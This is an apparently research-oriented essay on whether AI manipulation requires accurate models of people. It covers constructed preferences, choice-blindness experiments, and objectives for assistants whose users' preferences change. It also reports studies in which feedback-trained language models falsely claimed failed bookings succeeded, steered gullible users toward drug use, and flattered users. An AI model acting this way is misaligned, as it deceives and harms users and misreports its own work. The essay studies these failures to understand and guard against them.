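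The persuader could also use information to persuade her to choose B. If it shows her that A deserves only 1 for speed, B wins by 3 to 2 with equal weights. Her utility function stays the same, and a persuader that knew the function could have predicted the switch. After the argument about safety, however, her old utility function predicts the wrong plan, and it mispredicts other choices too. For example, she used to prefer a plan that scores 3 for speed and 0 for safety over one that scores 0 for speed and 2 for safety, by 3 to 2. She now prefers the second plan by 6 to 3.

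This contrast depends on how the persuader writes the utility function. Suppose a listener cares about safety only because accidents kill people. If she learns that they kill three times as many people as she thought, her weight on safety triples, but her concern for each life stays the same. A persuader who models that underlying concern could treat the change as the effect of new information. Some changes are harder to explain this way because the person has learned nothing.

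In an experiment Slovic describes in *The Construction of Preference*, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other groups saw the same programmes with one of the four cost and safety figures missing, and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Someone who filled in less than the life-saving programme's actual cost of $55 million, for example, would presumably have rejected it at that price. Judged by these answers, only 4% favoured the programme that saved more lives. People seem to have weighed lives and money differently depending on the type of question.

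Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering a question about them, instead of recalling preferences they already had. He applies this mainly to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, homes and surgery.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The best-known evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants first chose the bet they would rather play from each pair, and later priced each bet separately. Someone with a fixed utility function should give the higher price to the bet she chose.

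| Experiment | Chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot but priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 people, imaginary selling prices | 83% of safer choices | 6% of long-shot choices |
| 66 people, imaginary buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| 14 people, selling prices, bets played for money | 56% | 11% |

Most of the reversals went one way, whereas carelessness would produce them in both directions. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually by too little. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point. In the second experiment, the sizes of the prizes affected prices but not choices, while the sizes of the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

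In their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic reminded people of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider before giving a final one. One student chose the safer bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices. If he were also willing to buy at those prices, a dealer could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400, leaving him with no bet and 150 fewer points.

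Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the test with gamblers in Las Vegas. For one pair of bets, 87% of those who chose the safer bet asked a higher price for the long shot. Slovic recounts that the economists Grether and Plott then tried to discredit the finding. They listed 13 possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed their own experiments to remove them, but the reversals remained. Later economists eliminated the reversals in experimental markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency.

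Reversals don't prove that people have no settled preferences. In a later experiment, about two-thirds of them came from people overpricing the long shot. Someone might ask for at least $8 to give up the bet, but take $6 over the bet when offered a choice between them. She may know what she prefers but be bad at turning it into a price. Either way, her persuader needs to know which question she will face, and may be able to choose it. A dealer who wants her to value a long shot highly should ask her to price it.

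### Defending a choice that someone else made

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) used a card trick to test how well people know their own choices. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

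Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Including everyone who later claimed to have noticed raised the figure to no more than 26%. The reasons people gave for faces they had rejected were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real choices. Some praised features that only the swapped-in face had. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness". If people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, a persuader that asks for reasons may learn what sounds plausible to the recipient rather than what led to her choice.

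People may not care much about the face on a card, but they should care about their moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements, then used a glued slip of paper to reverse the meaning of two of them. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be allowed. When asked to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed opinion, and 53% argued unequivocally at least once for the opposite of their original opinion.

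In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues then tested whether such a trick could change how people meant to vote. Shortly before Sweden's 2010 election, they asked people which coalition they supported and how far they agreed with 12 policies that divided the left from the right. For 113 people, the experimenter secretly replaced enough of their answers to put them on the other side. He asked them to explain some of the answers, added up the score with them, and asked again how they intended to vote.

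People corrected only 22% of the altered answers they discussed. Their voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the false profile on a 100-millimetre scale. A comparison group of 47 people, who discussed their real answers, moved 1.7 millimetres towards their real profile. About 10% of those with altered answers switched from one coalition to the other, and 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. The researchers' headline figure is that 48% were open to changing sides, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after.

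In Caffier and colleagues' donation experiments, posts written for a false profile tended to put readers off. But the Swedish voters thought a false profile was their own, and argued for it themselves.

Other studies suggest that choice blindness has limits. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, conducted in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions. Its participants were also less confident about altered answers, even when they didn't report anything wrong. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that they can detect a swap without saying so, so someone who keeps quiet may have a preference that the experimenter can't see. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, but it claims only that this change happened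 "at least momentarily".

### Which preferences are stable enough to predict?

A person's choices can be predictable even if her preferences aren't perfectly fixed. The recipient comparing plans A and B will choose A as long as her weight on safety stays below 2, even if that weight drifts between 0.5 and 1.5 from day to day. If one plan is better on both qualities, she will choose it whatever positive weights she uses. Constructed preferences matter most when the options involve a trade-off and she is close to the point where she would switch.

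The experiments suggest that preferences are more stable for some kinds of choice than for others. Repeated trading with feedback removed preference reversals, so a persuader can probably rely more on the value someone puts on a familiar purchase than on the price they put on clean air. Slovic describes a study in which 41% of people preferred better air quality to a computer upgrade when they had to choose, but put a higher price on the upgrade.

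Strong opinions on a particular issue are also harder to reverse. In the survey of moral opinions, Hall and colleagues found that the more strongly people had agreed or disagreed, the more likely they were to notice a reversed answer, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at either end of the scale. How strong people considered their moral opinions in general didn't predict whether they would notice, so a persuader can't tell whose answers can be reversed by asking people how firm their views are in general.

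Party loyalty seems more stable than the policy opinions that are supposed to support it. Of the Swedish voters whom the false profile didn't influence, about half cited their ideology or past votes as a reason to ignore it. The comparison group's voting intentions hardly changed, which suggests that such intentions are easy to predict when nobody interferes with them. Hall and colleagues similarly point out that polls can forecast an election well and still fail to show how many voters could change their minds. A persuader has to predict the effect of its own interference, and evidence that people usually give the same answer twice only partly supports the idea that it can.

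### Which version of the person should an assistant serve?

An AI assistant that wants to help someone, not just persuade her, must also decide which of her wants to follow when they change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. "Do what Alice wants" could mean following either instruction. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that is easier than improving her diet. She would end up truly satisfied, but with a result that would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

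Carroll and colleagues model this by replacing the usual single reward function with a family of them, *R*<sub>θ</sub>. The person's "cognitive state", θ, covers everything that affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action by the AI system can change both the world and θ, so two versions of the same person may score the same event differently. They call the problem "normatively ambiguous" if no course of action is best according to every version she could become.

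In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. He scores each showing at −100 before he believes them and at +100 afterward. If doing nothing counts as 0, showing him the theories is worse than doing nothing by his original scores but better by his later ones.

| Whose scores count | 1 showing | 2 showings | 3 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −200 | −300 |
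| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 | 0 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +200 | +300 |

A system that follows Bob's initial preferences never shows him the material. One that follows his preferences at each moment shows him the material if it plans at least three steps ahead, because his later enjoyment outweighs his initial objection. One that follows his final preferences shows him the material even if it plans only one step ahead.

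The middle row adds up scores from two different reward functions, but Skalse and colleagues showed that the scale of a reward function often can't be determined from choices. If the converted Bob's scores were a tenth as large, the total would turn positive only at the twelfth showing. The system's decision could therefore change with the scale, even though Bob's preferences at each moment might be the same.

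Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such a system.

| Preferences the system follows | What this permits | What this forbids or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Those she had at the start | Resisting her later changes of mind | Helping her towards goals she doesn't yet have |
| Those she has at each moment | Changing her, if her later satisfaction makes up for the cost | Influence that costs her more than it later returns |
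| Those she has at the end | Any influence that she will approve of afterwards | Almost nothing, since her earlier objections don't count |
| Those she would have had without the system | Serving the person she would have become anyway | Helping her preferences improve beyond that |
| Those she has at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the system | Pleasing her in ways that leave her preferences alone | All influence on her preferences, including good teaching |
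| Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait | Plans that need several steps |
| One privileged set, such as those she would have after reflection | Whatever that set approves of | Whatever it rejects, even if she wants it now |
| All those she could come to have | Only what no version of her would rate below inaction | Often everything except inaction |

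A person's preferences can change even when an assistant follows the initial ones. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates being a poet, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it considers only his original ambition.

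If we appeal to what she would want after reflection, people can still disagree about what counts as good reflection. The Swedish voters were reflecting, in a sense, when they argued for answers they had never given. Carroll and colleagues accept that an objective based on one privileged set of preferences works well if someone picks the right set, but the right set can't be derived mathematically. The numbers in Bob's example could equally describe a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them, and many people would then want the assistant to go ahead.

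The last objective in the table avoids choosing between versions of a person, but it lets the assistant do very little. Suppose the recipient who compared A and B will get A unless the assistant acts. The assistant can't switch her to B, because she would rate B lower than A when she weighs speed and safety equally. It could switch her to a third plan that scores 3 for speed and 2 for safety, which beats A by 5 to 4 with equal weights and by 9 to 6 when safety counts triple. In Bob's case, the assistant couldn't act at all.

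Existing systems already optimise one or another of these objectives, usually without anyone having chosen it. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender trained to maximise clicks over time roughly follows the user's preferences at each moment. Chatbots are often trained on ratings that people give after reading a response, which is closer to following final preferences. A response can then score well even if it won the rater over by flattery or by hiding information.

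These cases are simple and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often. They also require a definition of what would have happened without the system, which may be hard to specify. But the system in these cases knows every reward function and exactly how its actions change them. So even a persuader with a perfect model of the recipient at every moment would still have to decide whether to serve the preferences she has now or those she would have later.

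### Predictions that come true because the persuader made them

If a persuader can change what someone wants, it can make its own forecasts correct. Suppose 100 people are choosing between plans A and B, and 30 of them give safety more than twice the weight of speed. Without any persuasion, those 30 would choose B and the other 70 would choose A. A persuader that wrongly believes everyone cares mostly about safety sends them all a message about accidents. The message persuades 50 of the 70 to switch to B, and the original 30 still choose it, so B gets 80 of the 100.

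The persuader forecast that everyone would choose B, and it was right about 80 people. An observer who knew everyone's original weights perfectly but ignored the message would have been right about only 50. The persuader described 30 of the 100 people correctly before it spoke, so its better score doesn't show that it understood the audience. It may not even have had a good response model, since "everyone will choose B" ignores how people differ.

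Checking only the final choice mixes what the persuader knew beforehand with what it caused. To separate the two, researchers could ask it to predict the choices of people who will receive no message. In this example its score would fall to 30%. They could also ask it to predict how each person would choose between other plans that trade speed against safety, and collect both the predictions and the choices before the persuasion starts.

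A persuader that learns from experience can make the same mistake. If it records each choice of B as evidence that the person has always cared most about safety, it will expect similar people to choose B without prompting. If a recommender turns Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories and then tracks his clicks, it will correctly infer that he now likes them. But it would be wrong to infer that he liked them before, or that someone who resembles the earlier Bob would want them.

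The Swedish election study comes close to testing this with real people. Voters whose false profile leaned more heavily to the other side tended to move further towards it. Hall and colleagues knew the profiles were wrong because they had made them up. A persuader that had arrived at the same profiles by mistake would have seen most voters accept them, defend them and move towards them, so it would have had little reason to suspect an error.

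## Does manipulation depend on an accurate model of the target?

Hall and colleagues shifted Swedish voters' intentions by crediting them with opinions they had never expressed. The researchers knew how each voter had really answered, but not why. Their success is a reason to be wary of a reassuring argument about AI systems:

1. A persuader can manipulate someone only if it has an accurate model of what she believes and wants.
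2. AI systems do not have such models.
3. So the risk that AI systems will manipulate people is limited.

### What counts as manipulation

Writers on manipulation do not agree on a definition. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify four features that a definition might include:

- Incentives: changing people's behaviour or beliefs increases the reward that the system receives in training.
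- Intent: the system's behaviour looks like the result of reasoning or planning about how its influence will serve some objective.
- Covertness: the person does not know how the system is trying to change her.
- Harm: the influence leaves her worse off.

A recommender system rewarded for watch time, for example, has an incentive to draw viewers into a long series that they finish only because they have already spent hours on it.

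Each of these features causes problems. A system might try a harmful trick once, at random, which seems more like an accident than manipulation. Harm is also hard to separate from benefit. For example, making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, mostly through inertia, and many people approve of the result. And a maths tutor has to influence what its students believe to be of any use.

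Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call influence persuasion if the target knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if the target knows about it but doesn't accept it. Manipulation doesn't require lies, since someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real recent crashes.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) put less weight on what the person notices. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens her ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. By this standard, a guilt trip could be manipulative even if she recognises it as one. They count the attempt itself as a harm, even if it fails, and any bad result as a further harm.

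Neither account requires the manipulator to understand its target accurately, though intent comes closest. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss requires the system to foresee the result of its action, which takes at least a response model. Under another, we judge the action by the system's own picture of the world, which may be wrong. A third, from the philosopher Baron, requires only that the manipulator have an aim and be reckless about how it achieves that aim. The first premise therefore has to be a claim about what works in practice, since it isn't true by definition.

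### Two kinds of model

The best evidence for the second premise comes from MindGames, where o3 did no better than chance against the bot when o3 had to find out what the bot knew and valued. But changing the format was enough for o1-preview to win most of its games, and training doubled Gemma's accuracy at predicting which flight a user would choose. Because developers can fix this weakness so easily, it offers little lasting protection.

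The argument also relies on two meanings of "model". MindGames tests whether a persuader can work out someone's beliefs and values and use them to plan. A persuader with a response model can skip this step. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders did so by sending whichever draft a second model predicted would work best. The first premise is therefore doubtful if "model" means an account of what someone believes and wants, because a response model may be enough. But if the term includes response models, the second premise is false, because AI systems can already learn them.

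The role of accuracy also depends on how the harm comes about. A system might exploit a weakness it has identified, learn from feedback which messages work, persuade people without adapting to them, or misjudge what someone wants.

### Exploiting a known weakness

Franke and van Rooij (2015) use game theory in *Strategies of Persuasion, Manipulation and Propaganda* to argue that a manipulator needs a weakness to exploit, because an ideally rational listener would usually see through the attempt.

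In an adaptation of one of their examples, a saver can keep her money in an account that pays 2 or move it to a fund whose return depends on which of six equally likely scenarios is true.

| Scenario | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return from the fund | −1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| Return from the account | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The fund returns 1.67 on average, so she prefers the account. Her adviser earns a commission on the fund and knows that scenario 1 is true. He tells her, truthfully, that scenarios 5 and 6 are impossible. The average over the other four is 2.5, so she moves her money and loses 1 instead of gaining 2.

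A saver who knew about the commission, and knew that the adviser had the full facts and could not lie, would ask why he stopped there. In scenario 3 or 4 he would simply have said so, because the fund then beats the account. His vagueness points to scenario 1 or 2, so she should leave her money where it is. The economists Milgrom and Roberts showed that if listeners always assume the worst about what a speaker has left out, the speaker gains nothing by leaving things out. (The prosecutor could still gain from a rational judge because he chose his investigation before he knew the truth and had to report whatever it found.)

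Real savers fall short of this ideal in several ways. A saver may not know, for example, that advisers earn commissions, in which case she has no reason for suspicion. The adviser should then avoid the subject, since even "I'm not doing this for the commission" could make her suspicious.

A listener may know about the speaker's commission but not think far enough ahead. Game theorists describe this with levels of reasoning. A level-0 listener believes whatever she hears, a level-1 speaker takes advantage of her, and a level-2 listener expects him to. Even a listener who can reason through every level may be deceived if she isn't sure how sophisticated the speaker is.

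She may also react to how the adviser describes her options. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. What they count as a loss depends on the starting point they have in mind, which a manipulator can influence. Franke and van Rooij cite evidence that parents respond better to a vaccination appeal about what their children could lose than to one about what their children could gain.

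Accuracy matters here because the adviser's trick fails if he mistakes a level-2 listener for a level-0 one. But he needs to know about only one weakness, not everything she values, and many weaknesses are so common that he needs no information about her in particular. Franke and van Rooij's conclusions come from mathematical models and a review of psychological research, so they do not show how often AI systems exploit such weaknesses.

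### Learning from feedback which messages work

A system can also learn to exploit people without representing why its messages work. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea.

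In another task, users talked to the assistant as they would to a therapist, and some gave good ratings when it encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did so, the assistant learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by background information supplied with each conversation. In the main version, this information implied that users in the first group were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint.

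Training can favour such targeting even when few users are susceptible. Suppose susceptible users give a rating of 1 for encouragement and 0 for honest advice, and everyone else does the opposite. If 2% are susceptible, giving everyone honest advice earns an average of 0.98, and giving everyone encouragement earns 0.02. Giving each group the response it prefers earns 1. The extra 0.02 rewards the system for finding any cue that separates the groups, even if it doesn't represent why they differ.

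So these assistants did have a model of their users, which linked certain cues to good ratings, though nobody had supplied it or asked for it.

Williams and colleagues struggled to prevent this. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks, but in the booking task the assistant learned to discourage users from booking rather than lie to them, which is harder to spot. The harmful models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

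These experiments are now two years old and involved no real users. They used small models, though larger ones with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. The results show what this kind of training can produce, but not how common the problem is in commercial products.

### When the system cannot tell users apart

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a system cannot tell which users want approval. They trained a small Qwen model to comfort simulated users and rewarded it according to how each user felt at the end. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of such users from 0% to 50%. They then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly. Reddit readers had judged half of the writers at fault.

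The model became more willing to tell anyone, not just approval-seekers, that they were not in the wrong. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of approval-seekers made it endorse at-fault writers 3 to 4 points more often.

To find out whether the model had become worse at recognising fault, Zhang and colleagues used two measures from signal-detection theory:

discrimination = *z*(share of blameless writers endorsed) − *z*(share of at-fault writers endorsed)

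bar for endorsement = −½ × (*z*(share of blameless writers endorsed) + *z*(share of at-fault writers endorsed))

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Before training, the model endorsed 61% of blameless writers and 34% of those at fault, which gives a discrimination of about 0.69 and a bar of about 0.07. Raising the share of approval-seekers from zero to 50% lowers the bar by about 0.46 and raises discrimination by about 0.12. The model then endorses about 79% of blameless writers and 50% of those at fault. It still distinguishes the two groups at least as well as before, but it tells half of the writers at fault that they did nothing wrong.

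Asking for honesty only slightly reduced the rise in endorsement of writers who were at fault. In the models trained with a quarter or half approval-seekers, endorsement rose by 11 points when these writers asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they didn't ask.

When the model could see each user's goal during training, it learned to target particular users, as Williams and colleagues' models had. At least 96% of the time, it endorsed users who wanted approval, whether or not they were at fault. It became less likely to endorse other users who were at fault.

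If the system can't tell users apart, endorsing everyone pays when

*s* × *a* > (1 − *s*) × *b*

where *s* is the share of users who want approval, *a* is the reward gained by endorsing one of them, and *b* is the reward lost by endorsing anyone else. With a quarter of users seeking approval, endorsing everyone pays as long as the others' ratings fall by less than a third of what the approval-seekers' ratings gain. In Zhang and colleagues' training, the model rarely challenged users, so it had little chance to learn that some of them might have preferred it.

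All the users in training were simulated, and most of the results come from one small model. Zhang and colleagues also tested public models that other developers had trained for empathy. When at-fault writers asked for honesty, five of the six usable models endorsed them more often than the original versions did, but these models had also changed in ways other than the empathy training.

### Telling people what they want to hear

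Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests for three forms of it: abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, agreeing with the user's stated opinions, and protecting the user's self-image.

The third form seems to be common. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which 11 models protected the user's self-image an average of 45 percentage points more than people did. In 48% of cases, the models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took.

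Evidence is mixed on whether training on human ratings causes sycophancy, though researchers often say it does. *Locating Sycophancy* argues that this is partly because a common measure, how often a model changes its answer, combines two causes. A model may switch because the user's claim strongly affects it or because it only weakly favored its original answer. Later stages of training change the strength of that initial preference much more than the effect of the user's claim.

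*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that users clearly preferred AI that validated them unconditionally. None of the participant traits the study examined significantly changed how sycophancy affected people's view of the model. A system could therefore win trust by agreeing with everyone, without learning how users differ.

Sycophancy might also help a system learn a user's weaknesses. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a user who keeps talking to an agreeable assistant about a conflict and gradually shares more sensitive details, which the assistant could then use to steer her. The paper presents this as a possibility that still needs testing.

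### Persuading without targeting

A persuader may also succeed without adapting to its audience. When o3 couldn't see the values assigned to people in MindGames, it asked them almost nothing and still persuaded about half of them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models achieved most of their persuasive effect without any personal information, and that the effect was larger when models made more factual claims.

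Moore and colleagues relate this to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a psychological theory that people judge a message on its content when they are willing and able to think about it. Otherwise they rely on rough positive or negative cues, which takes less effort and is what they do by default. A persuader can exploit this habit without knowing what any particular person wants. Moore and colleagues suggest that humans may still be better than models like o3 at persuading people who think carefully, but they have not tested this.

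Sending someone many reasons is not manipulative in itself, and it may be a good way to inform her if the reasons are true and relevant and she has time to consider them. It becomes manipulative, in Akbulut and colleagues' sense, when the persuader invents evidence or tries to stop her from weighing the reasons properly. For example, o3 invented evidence when it promised money for restoring kelp beds.

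Untargeted persuasion can also do more total damage than targeted persuasion. A message that leads 1% of ten million people to make a bad decision harms 100,000 people, while one that does the same to half of a carefully chosen group of 1,000 harms 500.

### Harm from a sincere mistake

In the cases so far, the system gained something from its influence. But an assistant trying to help can also do harm if it is wrong about what someone wants.

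Suppose an assistant is advising a patient about an operation. It correctly estimates that she rates the health benefit at 6, and guesses that she would rate the months of recovery at −2, so it thinks the operation is worth 4 to her. In fact she has young children to look after and would rate the recovery at −9, which makes the operation worth −3. The assistant doesn't mention the recovery time because it expects her to overreact to it.

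If the assistant had mentioned the recovery, she would have objected, and it could have learned that its estimate was wrong. Concealing the recovery removed that evidence. If the assistant had openly recommended the operation and told her everything, it would have given bad advice, but neither definition of manipulation would clearly apply. Leaving out the recovery to steer her choice is manipulative even though the assistant means well.

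Williams and colleagues found hints of this kind of paternalism. When they had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, the reasoning almost always included a defence of harmful encouragement as good for the user, and often approval of deceiving users for their own benefit. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its replies. Williams and colleagues think that training on ratings may have taught it to justify whatever earned a high rating, so it may be hard to tell a sincere mistake from a rationalisation.

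A better model of the patient would have prevented this harm, but a better model of the saver would have helped her adviser exploit her. If AI systems misunderstand people, as the second premise claims, that is a reason to worry about assistants that act on predictions of what people want. Even an accurate model wouldn't settle which preferences an assistant should serve when a person's preferences change.

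### What each safeguard covers

The four ways of doing harm call for different protections.

| Safeguard | Exploiting a known weakness | Learning from feedback | Persuading without targeting | Sincere mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on personal data and memory | Help if the weakness is specific to the person | May replace targeting with harm to everyone | Have little effect | May make mistakes more likely |
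| Disclosure | Helps if it reveals the motive | Helps only if someone knows what the system has learned | Helps if people then check the claims | Helps if it reveals the system's assumptions |
| Theory-of-mind tests | Measure one skill that may be involved | Miss it | Miss it | May reveal poor understanding |
| Measuring effects on people | Works if the test includes people with the weakness | Works if the test includes the users affected | Works | Works only if the test also asks what people wanted |

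Limiting a model's information about users can shift a problem instead of solving it. Zhang and colleagues' model targeted approval-seekers when it had information about what users wanted, and lowered its standards for everyone when it didn't. They did not test a privacy rule, but one that hid users' goals without changing the reward could have the same effect.

Disclosure can tell people that they are talking to an AI without revealing its goal, or reveal its goal without revealing its tactics. Carroll and colleagues point out that even designers may not understand how their systems influence people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface meant to expose manipulative tactics during the conversation, and proposes judging it by whether it reduces changes in users' beliefs. In the experiment with hidden heart-rate and pupil data, the chatbot's advantage shrank once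 people knew about the sensing, though the order of the sessions may have contributed.

A persuader that scores low on a theory-of-mind test can still be persuasive, because such tests deliberately rule out other ways of persuading. The MindGames bot responds only to the right facts, while a person may also respond to confidence, flattery, invented evidence or a new way of looking at her values.

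Suppose a persuader has a 6% chance of finding the right facts for someone and an independent 45% chance of persuading them with rhetoric. Its chance of succeeding by at least one of these is 1 − 0.94 × 0.55, or about 48%. If its ability to find the right facts fell to zero, it would still succeed 45% of the time. The test score measures the 6% and gives almost no information about the 45%. Likewise, a high success rate does not show that the persuader understands people.

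Measuring effects on people is the most direct approach, but an average can hide harm to a small group. If a system moves 2% of users by 50 points on some scale and doesn't affect the rest, the average effect is 1 point. A test with 100 randomly chosen people has a 13% chance of including no susceptible users. Testers need to look for people who respond unusually strongly, and to check how the system behaves with the kinds of users it interacted with in training.

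### Testing for manipulation directly

Akbulut and colleagues measured both manipulative tactics and their effects in nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The 10,101 participants lived in the UK, the US and India. They considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, and then had a chance to act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. (The funds, supplements and charities were fictional.)

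About a third of the participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model that also had a hidden goal, but the researchers didn't tell it to use manipulative tactics and told it not to deceive people or make up information. The rest read one-sided information cards.

The researchers used another language model to check the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of responses from the model with instructions to manipulate and 8.8% of responses from the model without them.

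More than tripling the rate of manipulative tactics made no significant difference to the results on public policy. Both versions of the model influenced people more than the cards did, but neither was significantly more effective than the other. The other subjects gave a mixed picture:

- On investments, instructions to manipulate made the model better at strengthening opinions that people already held, but not at reversing opinions or getting people to invest their bonus.
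- On health, the model with these instructions reversed more opinions than either the other model or the cards. The model without them was less effective than the cards at strengthening existing opinions.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it attacked other people or groups or made the person doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons.

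Counting tactics is therefore a poor way to predict influence. Influence is also a poor measure of manipulation, because Akbulut and colleagues' measure of success includes people persuaded by good arguments. The comparison with cards also doesn't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of having a conversation. Results from one country may not hold in another, since participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

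### What the law and company policies cover

The EU AI Act does not require a manipulative system to understand its target. Bundesnetzagentur, in *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, lists four conditions for the ban in Article 5(1)(a), all of which must hold:

1. Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
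3. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a company can break the law without meaning to manipulate anyone, because an effect is enough for the third condition. This matters for systems that learn manipulative behaviour from feedback, since the word "purposefully" in the second condition is harder to apply to them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), published while the law was still a draft, suggests treating a system as having intent if its behaviour reflects reasoning or planning towards an objective, even if it doesn't reason as a person would.

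Article 5(1)(b) bans the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities related to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, according to *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' experiment were gullible or relied too much on a chatbot, which doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. Encouraging them to take drugs might still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

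The significant-harm requirement excludes much of what researchers measure. A chatbot that wrongly reassures people about their quarrels may harm each of them only slightly, even if the total harm is large. Under Recital 29 of the Act, common and lawful commercial practices, such as ordinary advertising, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. An assistant that gives bad advice openly, because it has misunderstood what someone wants, would probably also fall outside Article 5, since it uses no manipulative or deceptive technique.

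Akbulut and colleagues note that the Act and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI both define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue that developers should also measure a model's manipulative behaviour, because developers can observe it before release and it might predict the model's effects on people. In their own studies, however, the behaviour did not consistently predict those effects.

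Companies address the risk under different policies. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks from its most capable models. Its report on Gemini 3 Pro under that framework included earlier results from Akbulut and colleagues' studies. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework and left it to other policies, including its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. A rule against manipulation doesn't by itself commit a company to measure how strongly a new model influences people before releasing it.
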